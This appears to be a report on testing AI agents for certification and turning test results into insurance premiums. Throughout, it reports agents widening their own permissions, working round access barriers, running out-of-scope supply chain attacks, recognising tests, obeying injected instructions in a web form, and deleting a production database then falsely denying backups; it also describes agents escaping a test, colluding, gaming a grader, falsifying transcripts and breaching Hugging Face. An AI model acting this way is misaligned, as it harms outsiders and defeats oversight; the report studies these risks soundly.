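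Agents sometimes widen permissions on their own. In one simulated task at OpenAI, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every action available through the helper's chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. A certificate listing the permissions on the day of the audit will be out of date after such a change, even if no staff member has changed the settings.

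An agent's instructions can affect its behavior as much as its tools do. OpenAI deliberately gave its models ambiguous requests and confusing permissions in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project management software. It ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when to stop and ask the user for approval.

| Unintended outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
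|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

These tasks were designed to cause mistakes, so the percentages don't describe ordinary office work, but they do show how much a deployer can change an agent's behaviour by editing its instructions. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about 80%. If a retailer tested Sol with the policy and later removed it because customers disliked the extra questions, Sol would make unauthorised transactions at roughly five times the tested rate in situations like these. Astra depended on the policy much less, which makes it easier to certify for deployers who will edit its instructions.

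### Long sessions and memory

The simulated caller in the sofa test hung up after eight exchanges, but other agents work for much longer. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra's median successful run in an AISI hacking exercise took 42.6 hours. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step, the chance of at least one is about 2% over 20 steps and 18% over 200. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but a model works from the record of the session so far, so an early error can cause several more.

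Agents also run into more obstacles on longer tasks. OpenAI tested how its models respond to obstacles by starting them partway through a task, just after an access error or a content rule had stopped them. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off the outer safeguards that would have stopped many of these attempts. A test that begins with a fresh conversation and a working system will rarely produce such situations. Testers of business agents could copy OpenAI's approach with little effort, for example by starting the sofa call after four refusals and a failed payment.

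Memory can change an agent between sessions. Suppose a manager tells the retailer's agent to refund one customer whose sofa arrived six weeks late, and the agent stores the note "late deliveries qualify for a refund". Later customers will deal with an agent that differs from the certified one, though its model, tools and instructions are the same. If the testers clear the memory before each scenario, they can repeat their results easily but will never find this fault. To find it, they would have to run a few hundred conversations in a row without clearing the memory.

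Williams and colleagues simulated only the next reply in each conversation. They report that in early trials, simulating several replies didn't noticeably improve their forecasts, which suggests that length matters less in chat. But their main study used ChatGPT conversations, and an agent that keeps notes and works for hours has more opportunities to go wrong.

### A new foundation model

When a provider replaces an agent's foundation model, the agent may get better in one respect and worse in another. In September 2026, AISI compared three OpenAI models on difficult hacking challenges and counted how often they carried out supply chain attacks against targets outside the scope of the test. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed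 such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI ran these tests in simulation, so no real software was at risk, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

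The wording of the task also had a large effect. In an earlier set of AISI results, published in OpenAI's system card, Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The 12% rate without that instruction is well below the later 29.2%, so the two sets of results shouldn't be combined.

In OpenAI's own tests, the same upgrade looks like a clear improvement. OpenAI gave the models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In the workplace tests without the confirmation policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%. A vendor would expect a safer agent from OpenAI's results alone and a less safe one from AISI's. Both results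 could be right, because the tests put the models in different situations.

An upgrade sometimes changes little. In AISI tests reported in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 broke the rules of hacking exercises in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Sol in 12.6%. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs, and if the others had about as many, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

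A more capable model also creates risks that the old one was too weak to pose. In the hacking exercise with the 42.6-hour runs, Sol failed every time, while Astra took control of the simulated network in every run it completed. The network had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off, so the result doesn't mean that Astra could break into any company. But an agent may pass a test because it lacks the skill to do harm. If the retailer's agent never got past the login to the payment system, the testers can't tell whether it respected the barrier or was unable to break it, and only respect for the barrier would be likely to carry over to an upgraded model.

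This means a vendor can't rely on the provider's summary of a new model and has to repeat its own tests for the harms its insurance policy covers, though none of this suggests that a refund agent will start attacking software.

### Contact with other agents

In tests, simulated customers usually imitate people, but some of the retailer's real customers may soon be shopping agents acting for people. Such an agent could send hundreds of messages without getting tired, and might pass on instructions that its owner never saw.

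In one test, OpenAI gave models a browsing task and access to a simulated message board with messages urging them to act improperly, for instance by disclosing private information. One model, Sol, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions 52% of the time. Another, Astra, engaged in 27% of runs and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so a retailer should expect much lower rates from Sol in use.

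In OpenAI's hacking tasks with the forbidden target, nobody had asked the models to work with others, but 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included some speculation about whether other agents were present and could be contacted. For Astra the share was under 4%, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. OpenAI acknowledges that none of these measurements cover agents that work for the same user in the same system, although it noticed such agents communicating in internal tests. A business has this arrangement if it runs separate agents for orders, refunds and complaints, and testing each agent alone will not show what happens when the complaints agent tells the refund agent that a payment has been approved.

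### Agents that recognise a test

Some models notice that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw in Astra were not substantial evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, partly because Astra so often mentioned being evaluated and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

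Models recognise tests less often when the tasks are realistic. When Williams and colleagues replayed ordinary ChatGPT conversations, models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in live use. Tasks that require tools are harder to simulate realistically. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with a language model producing the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original work was 0.76%, but several models had done that work, so the comparison is rough. Small details can also reveal a test. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

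These rates count only what the model writes in its reasoning, so they may miss some cases. They also don't show which way the behaviour changes. A model that notices a test may follow the rules more carefully, or it may take more risks because it assumes nothing is real.

Suppose the retailer's agent gives a wrong answer about returns in 1% of real calls, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a random 9.6% of the tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.90%. If it recognises half of them, the rate will be 0.5%, and an insurer that relies on that figure will get twice as many claims as it expects. The tests would understate the failure rate even more if the agent mainly recognised the ones it would otherwise fail, which is plausible for attack scenarios because they tend to look the most artificial.

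For most of what a customer-service agent gets wrong, the smaller error seems more likely. An agent that spots a test may check the returns policy more thoroughly, but it can't avoid a mistake that it doesn't know it is making. Recognition is a more serious problem in tests of whether an agent obeys a rule it understands, such as a ban on refunds above $500. In those tests, testers can compare the failure rate in runs where the agent's reasoning mentions a test with the rate in runs where it doesn't. When OpenAI removed every coding task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so recognition does not appear to explain the improvement. A vendor that rents its model may not be able to run this kind of check, because providers don't always show customers the model's full reasoning, and even Apollo lacked access to Sol's.

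### What carries over from tests to use

Limits enforced by ordinary software carry over best from tests to use. A payment system set to reject refunds above $500 will reject them whatever the caller says and whichever model the agent runs on, until somebody changes the setting.

Failures found in tests also tend to recur in use. If the agent promised refunds to persistent callers in 20 of 200 tests, some persistent customers will get the same promise, even if the rate differs. Known weaknesses can remain after a change of model. In the 2025 competition, attacks that succeeded against the more resistant models usually worked on less resistant ones too, and models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses. This is another reason to keep a fixed list of old attacks. Shared weaknesses also add to the accumulation risk of an insurer whose clients all use one provider.

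Tests before deployment may be better at ranking agents than at predicting how often they will cause problems in use. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult workplace tests, Astra had unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for Sol. Astra also did better in the replayed coding tasks, which were much closer to real work, with 34 serious flags against 73, a difference too large to put down to chance. But Astra's rate in the coding tasks was only 0.063% (34 flags in 54,218 tasks), about one fiftieth of its rate in the workplace tests. The two exercises measured somewhat different behaviour, and the second was still a simulation. A buyer could have used the workplace results to choose correctly between the two models, but the 3.4% would probably be far too pessimistic as a forecast for everyday use.

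Insurers would most like to compare agents' scores before launch with the claims made on them afterwards. Williams and colleagues come closest to this, with 60 comparisons of forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour, each for one kind of misbehaviour in one model release. The correlation between the two rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect match. The simulations could therefore be used to distinguish common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones, but this is less impressive than it sounds because misbehaviour that was common in one model was usually common in the next.

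The study also excluded ChatGPT's enterprise customers and the companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, which include most of the businesses that would buy insurance for an agent. It counted misbehaviour whether or not anybody lost money, so an insurer can't use it to predict whether 2,000 wrong answers a year will lead to two claims or 200. That depends on how many customers act on a wrong answer, notice the loss and ask for their money back.

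## Five real failures compared with what testing would have found

The five incidents below are a wrong answer, a deleted database, a security flaw, a model update and a test that itself caused damage. The comparisons with AIUC-1 are this report's own analysis of the published accounts, and no court, company or insurer has endorsed them. They are also hypothetical. AIUC launched on 23 July 2025, after three of the five incidents and five days before researchers reported a fourth.

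### Air Canada's chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights, applied for the refund six days later and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

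Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The ruling mentions no evidence that Air Canada had ever tested the chatbot. A report on outside testing for hallucinations, like the one D002 requires, might have helped the airline's defence, unless the report listed this mistake as unresolved.

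Trout and colleagues describe the refund policy as hallucinated, but the ruling doesn't establish that. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The reply may have been a stored answer that somebody wrote incorrectly or forgot to update.

An ordinary test could have found the wrong answer, whether it was stored or generated by a language model. A tester could have asked whether a customer can claim the bereavement fare after travelling, then compared the answer with the airline's own page. If the answer was stored, one attempt would have been enough. If a language model gave the wrong answer in 5% of conversations, 60 attempts would have had a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Thinking to ask about bereavement fares is harder, because an airline has so many rules. To cover them, a tester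 can write at least one question for every rule on the website, which is dull but easy to automate.

Only some of the safeguards in D001 would have helped. Checking each answer against the bereavement page would probably have caught the conflict. Citations, which D001 also covers, would not have, because the chatbot did link to the right page. An auditor who verified only that the answers carried links would therefore have passed it. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

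Complaints also gave the airline a chance to limit the loss. Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply on 5 February 2023. Three days later, almost three months after Moffatt first applied, a representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. One refund of C$650 is too small to matter to an insurer, but if 1,000 customers had relied on the same answer in those months, the airline would have owed them C$650,000.

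### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was using it in a twelve-day experiment. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted his production database, the live database holding a company's real records. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him he could not restore an earlier version. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and the restoration had worked.

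The loss was therefore modest. Lemkin lost time, and NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised him a refund and an investigation. Without a usable backup, Lemkin would have lost all his data, a first-party loss, and might have had a claim against Replit, subject to any cap in its contract.

The outside test under D004 fits this case closely, since myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists unauthorised actions among the things the test covers. Testers could declare a freeze, give the agent a fault that it could fix only by changing something, and watch what it does.

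Testing might easily miss this failure. If the agent breaks the freeze in one of every 2,000 sessions with a freeze, 500 tests have only a 22% chance of catching it. Even if the tests catch it and the vendor's repair makes it ten times rarer, a million such sessions will still produce about 50 forbidden changes.

If the agent's account has no permission to change the production database, the agent's failure rate hardly matters. After the incident, Replit began separating development databases, where the agent works, from production databases. Masad wrote that the purpose was "to prevent this categorically". An auditor can check the settings for this separation and confirm it within minutes by trying to delete a dummy production table with the agent's credentials.

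Separation does not remove the risk entirely, because somebody still has to apply the agent's changes to the live system and could miss a destructive command among them. Human approval at that step would help, but it is supplemental in AIUC-1 (D003.4), so a company buying a coding agent should ask whether the vendor has it. Replit also added a planning-only mode, where users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code.

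Backups limited the loss more than anything else. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Masad said Replit had them. The agent's false statement about the backups could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a customer who believed it might have spent weeks rebuilding the data by hand. A test that only checked whether the database survived would have missed the false statement. Lemkin also alleged that the agent had hidden bugs by inventing data and reports. The logs that E015 requires should therefore come from the database and the platform, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

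### Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is a platform on which companies build agents that work with customer records stored in Salesforce. On 28 July 2025, the security firm Noma reported a flaw in it. The Hacker News (2025) lists the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the standard scale. It affected companies that used Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions from a public web form into sales records. An attacker could put hidden instructions in the form. When the agent later read the record, it might obey them and send customer data out of the company.

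The published accounts describe only a possible theft, so the known cost is Salesforce's repair work. In a real attack, the companies using the platform would have borne much of the loss, because they would have had to investigate, tell their own customers and perhaps pay compensation. Every company with the feature switched on had the same flaw, so one attacker could have caused losses at many insured companies.

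Several AIUC-1 requirements apply, including quarterly test attacks by third parties (B001) and technical limits on the services an agent can reach (B006). The requirement against leaking personal data in outputs is a better match than the one the newsletter Resilient Cyber stresses, which stops one customer's data from reaching another customer on a shared platform. In this case, the data would have gone to an outsider.

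Testing can find a flaw like this, since Noma did, but a tester who attacks the agent only through its chat window would miss it. The tester has to put the instructions into the web form, have an employee ask the agent to process the new record, and see whether data leaves the system. *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, a page advertising software with 209 security tests, claims full coverage of the security requirements it lists. A buyer should also ask which of the agent's inputs the tests used, because a vendor can cover every requirement and still never test the form.

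The test also needs the real network settings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that part of the weakness was an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Testing on a copy of the system that blocks all outside traffic would have missed the problem. A domain can also expire the day after a successful test, with no change to the agent. An automated daily check of who owns each trusted domain would detect the change and cost almost nothing.

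Salesforce secured the domain again and restricted where agents can send data. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents' output from going to untrusted addresses. An attacker may still trick the agent into collecting customer records, as easily as before, but the agent can't send them to an address that isn't on the list of trusted addresses.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

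In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

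Nobody has estimated the cost of those five days. OpenAI bore the cost of withdrawing the update, and users bore any harm from bad advice. The case is relevant to any business whose agent runs on a model that someone else can change, although ChatGPT was not acting as an agent here.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched the update.

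A test for sycophancy would have been easy to write. For the furniture retailer's agent, the tester could ask whether a made-to-measure sofa can be returned, both neutrally and as a customer who is certain it can, and count how often the answer changes. AIUC-1 would not necessarily have prompted anyone to do this. ElevenLabs lists high-risk advice among the harmful outputs the standard covers, and sycophancy can lead to such advice, but a vendor could reasonably leave sycophancy itself off its list of harms.

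The trial with real users had a subtler problem. OpenAI had begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the signals for training the model, which it believes may have made the model more agreeable. It also uses thumbs-up ratings as one of the measures in such trials. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. The retailer could make the same mistake by judging its agent on customer satisfaction, because customers will give high marks to an agent that promises them refunds.

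Quarterly testing would probably have come at the wrong time. An outside tester who examines a model on one day in every 90 has about a one in 18 chance of testing it during a given five-day period. E004 requires vendors to approve a change of foundation model, but they can only approve changes they know about. OpenAI admits it did not announce this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The vendor of a business agent can protect itself by using a fixed version of the model, where the provider offers one, and running its own tests before switching to the next version.

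Monitoring after release and the ability to roll back the update limited the harm. If OpenAI had released the update to only 1% of users for the first week, it would have limited the harm further, because about 5 million people would have had the sycophantic model instead of up to 500 million. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good.

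### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known weakness into a working attack. Hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype that did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because they would have hidden what the models could do. This is normal in such tests, but it left the test environment's isolation as the main protection for everyone outside.

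OpenAI also gave outside researchers access to its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The researchers come from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account, but they report that any removal important to their conclusions is marked in the text.

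The agents were trying to get a good score. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could fool it. Under either explanation, the test gave the agents a reason to cheat.

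OpenAI had several warnings:

- **Around 26 May,** a team at the company noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- **On 27 June,** a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym tests, but the people on call advised that the run need not stop.
- **On 5 July,** after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed cyber testing two days later.

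The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its models until 20 July. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, though it found no sign that public models or datasets had changed, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports. The immediate loss fell on a company that had no part in the test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but this does not settle who should pay for the loss.

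An AIUC-1 certificate would have been little help, because it covers a vendor's agent in use, not a laboratory's experiments on a prototype. The closest requirement is B006, on technical limits and alerts. OpenAI had both, so an auditor could have correctly recorded a network boundary and a monitoring system. The boundary failed because the agents found weaknesses that nobody knew about, and nobody stopped the run after the June alert.

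More simulated tests might not have prevented the break-in either, because the events of May and June had already shown, without harming outsiders, that the agents would look for a way out. Checking the tasks might have helped more. OpenAI could have removed the tasks that no model had solved, or given agents less time on them, since agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. But some unsolved tasks are possible, and the hardest ones are the most informative about a stronger model.

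OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what to look for. Its new rule for responders addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

The investigation also affects how far an insurer can trust a test record. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined, where agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The researchers published without seeing OpenAI's report, and the two accounts may refer to different records. A tester can guard against falsification by recording the agent's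 actions from outside the environment it runs in.

Deployed agents are probably much less dangerous than these were. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its coding product cut attacks on forbidden systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of their earlier rate. But Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar escapes from testing, and METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay contained.

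Commercial testers face a milder version of the same risk when they test an agent in its live system. Before the first run, the contract should state who pays for damage to outsiders, and somebody should have the authority to stop the test without asking the people who need its results.

### Which safeguard mattered most

The table sorts the incidents by the safeguard that did the most, or would have done the most, to prevent or limit the loss. The sources of failure follow a classification that AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board. This classification separates faults in the model from other faults, such as those in data, configuration, access and human oversight.

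These five incidents illustrate kinds of failure, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how often each kind happens. Each became public because a customer went to a tribunal, a user posted about it or a company published an account.

| Incident | Source of failure | Who bore the loss | Would simulated tests have found it? | Most effective safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | Model or data | Air Canada | Yes, with ordinary questions about its published rules | Testing |
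| Salesforce Agentforce | Configuration, with a risk of malicious use | Salesforce, for the repair | Yes, with attacks through the web form | Testing, with permissions as the repair |
| Replit's coding agent | Access | Lemkin and Replit | Perhaps, if testers staged a freeze often enough | Permissions, with backups to limit the loss |
| GPT-4o update | Model | OpenAI, and users who received bad advice | Only with a test for sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked | Monitoring, with a quick return to the old version |
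| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Access and human oversight | Mainly Hugging Face | The test itself caused the harm | None: the boundary failed, and staff did not act on the alerts in time |

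## Turning test results into a premium

Five incidents are far too few to set a price from, and insurers have few past claims to add. Trout and colleagues therefore propose a formula that starts from test scores, usage and estimated costs.

### The formula and its inputs

Their formula is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × safeguards × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Severity is the average cost of a harmful failure, probability is the chance of such a failure per use, and exposure is the number of uses. The other three terms above the line are multipliers. A multiplier of 0.8 for good safeguards would cut the price by a fifth, and one of 1.5 for financial services would raise it by half. Dividing by the term below the line adds the insurer's margin, which in practice must also cover staff and other costs. Trout and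 colleagues call the formula schematic and give no values for the multipliers.

| Input | Where it would come from | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Past incidents, similar losses without AI, and red teaming for the worst cases | Good figures for familiar losses such as data breaches, but public AI incident databases rarely give costs |
| Probability | Tests of the agent | Test scores, for agents that have been through testing |
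| Exposure | Counts of conversations or calls to the model | The customer's own logs; direct feeds from model providers are mostly a proposal |
| Safeguards | Audits and system settings | Evidence that a safeguard is present, but no claims data on how much it saves |
| Sector | Losses in similar businesses | Underwriters' judgement |
| Accumulation | Models of failures that hit many policyholders | Early research, with no established model |

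Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or headcount, but the agents of two retailers with the same revenue may handle 20,000 and 2 million conversations a year. If the agents are equally reliable, the second retailer's expected loss is 100 times the first's.

The multiplier for safeguards gives a vendor a reason to install them. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. Trout and colleagues would also reward stronger designs more than weaker ones. One stronger design is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that keeps an agent's instructions separate from the outside data it reads. It protects more firmly than a filter that looks for suspicious text, which a creative attacker may get past.

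But an insurer can easily count a safeguard twice. If testers ran the agent with its answer filter switched on, the failure rate already includes the filter's effect. If the insurer then took 25% off the premium for having the filter, claims that should have taken 60% of the premium would take 80%. A discount makes more sense for safeguards the tests didn't measure, such as backups or a rehearsed plan for shutting the agent down, because these reduce the cost of a failure.

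### A premium for the retail chain

The large retail chain from the earlier example has 2 million conversations a year, and its agent had five serious failures in 5,000 tests. That gives an estimated 2,000 serious failures a year. The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose 0.5% of these failures become claims and the average claim costs $20,000. The insurer would then expect ten claims a year, or $200,000 in losses. If 60% of the premium pays claims and the three multipliers are all 1, the premium is $200,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $333,000.

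| Assumption | Expected claims a year | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | $200,000 | $333,000 |
| Failure rate at its lower bound (800 failures) | 4 | $80,000 | $133,000 |
| Failure rate at its upper bound (4,200 failures) | 21 | $420,000 | $700,000 |
| 0.1% of failures become claims | 2 | $40,000 | $67,000 |
| 2% of failures become claims | 40 | $800,000 | $1,333,000 |
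| Starting point plus a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a $20 million loss | 10, plus the rare loss | $400,000 | $667,000 |

About $133,000 of the $333,000 is left for brokers, staff, capital and profit. A certificate at the upper end of AIUC's five- to six-figure price range would use up most of that if the insurer had to pay for it.

The chain might also balk at the price. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for dedicated cover of generative AI. If the chain spends $500,000 a year on liability insurance, 10% more is $50,000. Some of those leaders may be willing to pay much more than 10%, but the survey doesn't show how many would pay two-thirds more.

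The last row of the table could represent an agent that sends the chain's whole customer file to a stranger. Like the lender's leak in the earlier example, this is far too rare for 5,000 ordinary tests to reveal, yet it doubles the expected loss. The insurer has to estimate this risk from other evidence, such as the cost of past data breaches and an engineer's judgement of how the agent could cause one.

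### From failures to claims

The least certain number in the calculation is the share of failures that become claims. The test results imply between about 800 and 4,200 failures a year for the chain, a fivefold range. The table's range for the share that become claims, 0.1% to 2%, is twentyfold, and no test result rules out a figure outside it.

Testers can't measure this share because it depends on what customers do after the conversation. Jake Moffatt spent months pursuing Air Canada over about C$650, and many people would have given up. The share also depends on whether the chain refunds small losses without argument. If it does, few customers will sue, but the chain may claim the refunds from its insurer.

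Many losses may never appear in an insurer's records. Rajiv Dattani of AIUC told The Cognitive Revolution that large enterprises typically lose around a million dollars from AI, while smaller companies lose thousands or tens of thousands and often write the money off. Unclaimed losses keep premiums down. But once companies buy a policy that explicitly covers AI, they have a reason to report losses they used to absorb, so the share of failures that become claims could rise even if the agent doesn't change.

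The chain could use its own records to estimate the share of wrong answers that lead to a claim. It would find 1,000 wrong answers in old transcripts and check whether each customer claimed within the following year. If five did, the estimate would be 0.5%, with a plausible range of about 0.2% to 1%. That is no more precise than the failure rate from 5,000 tests, but it is far better than a guess. A new agent has no transcripts, so the insurer would have to use mistakes by human staff. Customers may be quicker to complain about a machine, so this estimate could be too low.

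To avoid part of the problem, Dattani suggests that the insurer and the customer agree on a fixed payment for a specified kind of failure, such as $1 million if the agent does something well outside its intended behaviour. The insurer then has to estimate the chance of that failure, which is closer to what tests measure, and doesn't have to predict the outcome of a court case. But the payment may be far above or below the customer's actual loss.

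*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent's logs to estimate the cost of claims. Its program sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect and three other features. An action that changes nothing scores zero, however suspicious it looks. The program combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the chance and size of a claim. The premium for the same agent therefore depends on where it is used, since deleting a table might cost nothing in a test database and millions in a bank's live one.

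In Xu and colleagues' simulated set of 25,000 tasks, charging every user of a product the same price was off by an average of $17,700 per task, while pricing from the logs was off by $569. But the researchers' own rules determined the losses, so this mostly shows how much the price should vary from task to task if those rules are right. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the program's assessments unchanged, which supports the rules, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On 5,000 real coding sessions, the scores were only slightly better than chance at identifying the risky ones (0.637, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers also conclude that the method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because a general-purpose agent's past tasks are a poor guide to its next ones.

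### How claims would gradually replace tests

Once the chain has been insured for a few years, the insurer can compare its forecast with the claims that arrived. Actuaries usually blend the two:

new estimate = Z × (average claims per year) + (1 − Z) × (claims forecast from tests)

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of years of claims, and k is the number of years of claims the insurer thinks the tests are worth. Suppose the tests forecast ten claims a year, k is 2, and four claims arrive in the first year. Z is then one third, and the new estimate is eight claims a year. After four years with an average of four claims a year, Z is two thirds and the estimate is six.

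This assumes that old claims are as informative as new ones. If claims instead become half as informative each year, all the past years together are never more informative than two recent ones (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Z then stays below one half, and the insurer always relies on tests.

The insurer can improve the forecast by splitting it into two parts: the failure rate and the share of failures that become claims. The failure rate changes with every new model, so it should come from fresh tests. The share that become claims depends mainly on customers, courts and the deployer's refund policy, which change more slowly, so the insurer can refine it using claims from several similar businesses, even after their agents have changed. If the tests predict 24,000 failures across twelve retail chains and 60 claims arrive, the insurer can assume that 0.25% of the failures predicted for the next chain will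 become claims. If the tests overstated the failures by half, that percentage is too low, but the forecast of claims is still right as long as the tests overstate the next chain's failures by the same proportion.

Claims also arrive late. Trout and colleagues note that lawsuits often end months or years after the incident and that many companies settle out of court. An insurer that counts only the claims it has paid by the end of its first year will underestimate that year's losses.

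Large claims take longest to show up in the average. The chain's $20,000 average could come from 99% of claims at about $10,000 and 1% at $1 million. With ten claims a year, the insurer has a 61% chance of seeing no million-dollar claim in five years. Its average claim would then be about $10,000, and it and a competitor with the same experience might both halve their prices at the same time.

### Fewer incidents per use, and larger ones

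Some evidence suggests that agents are failing less often per use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% in two years.

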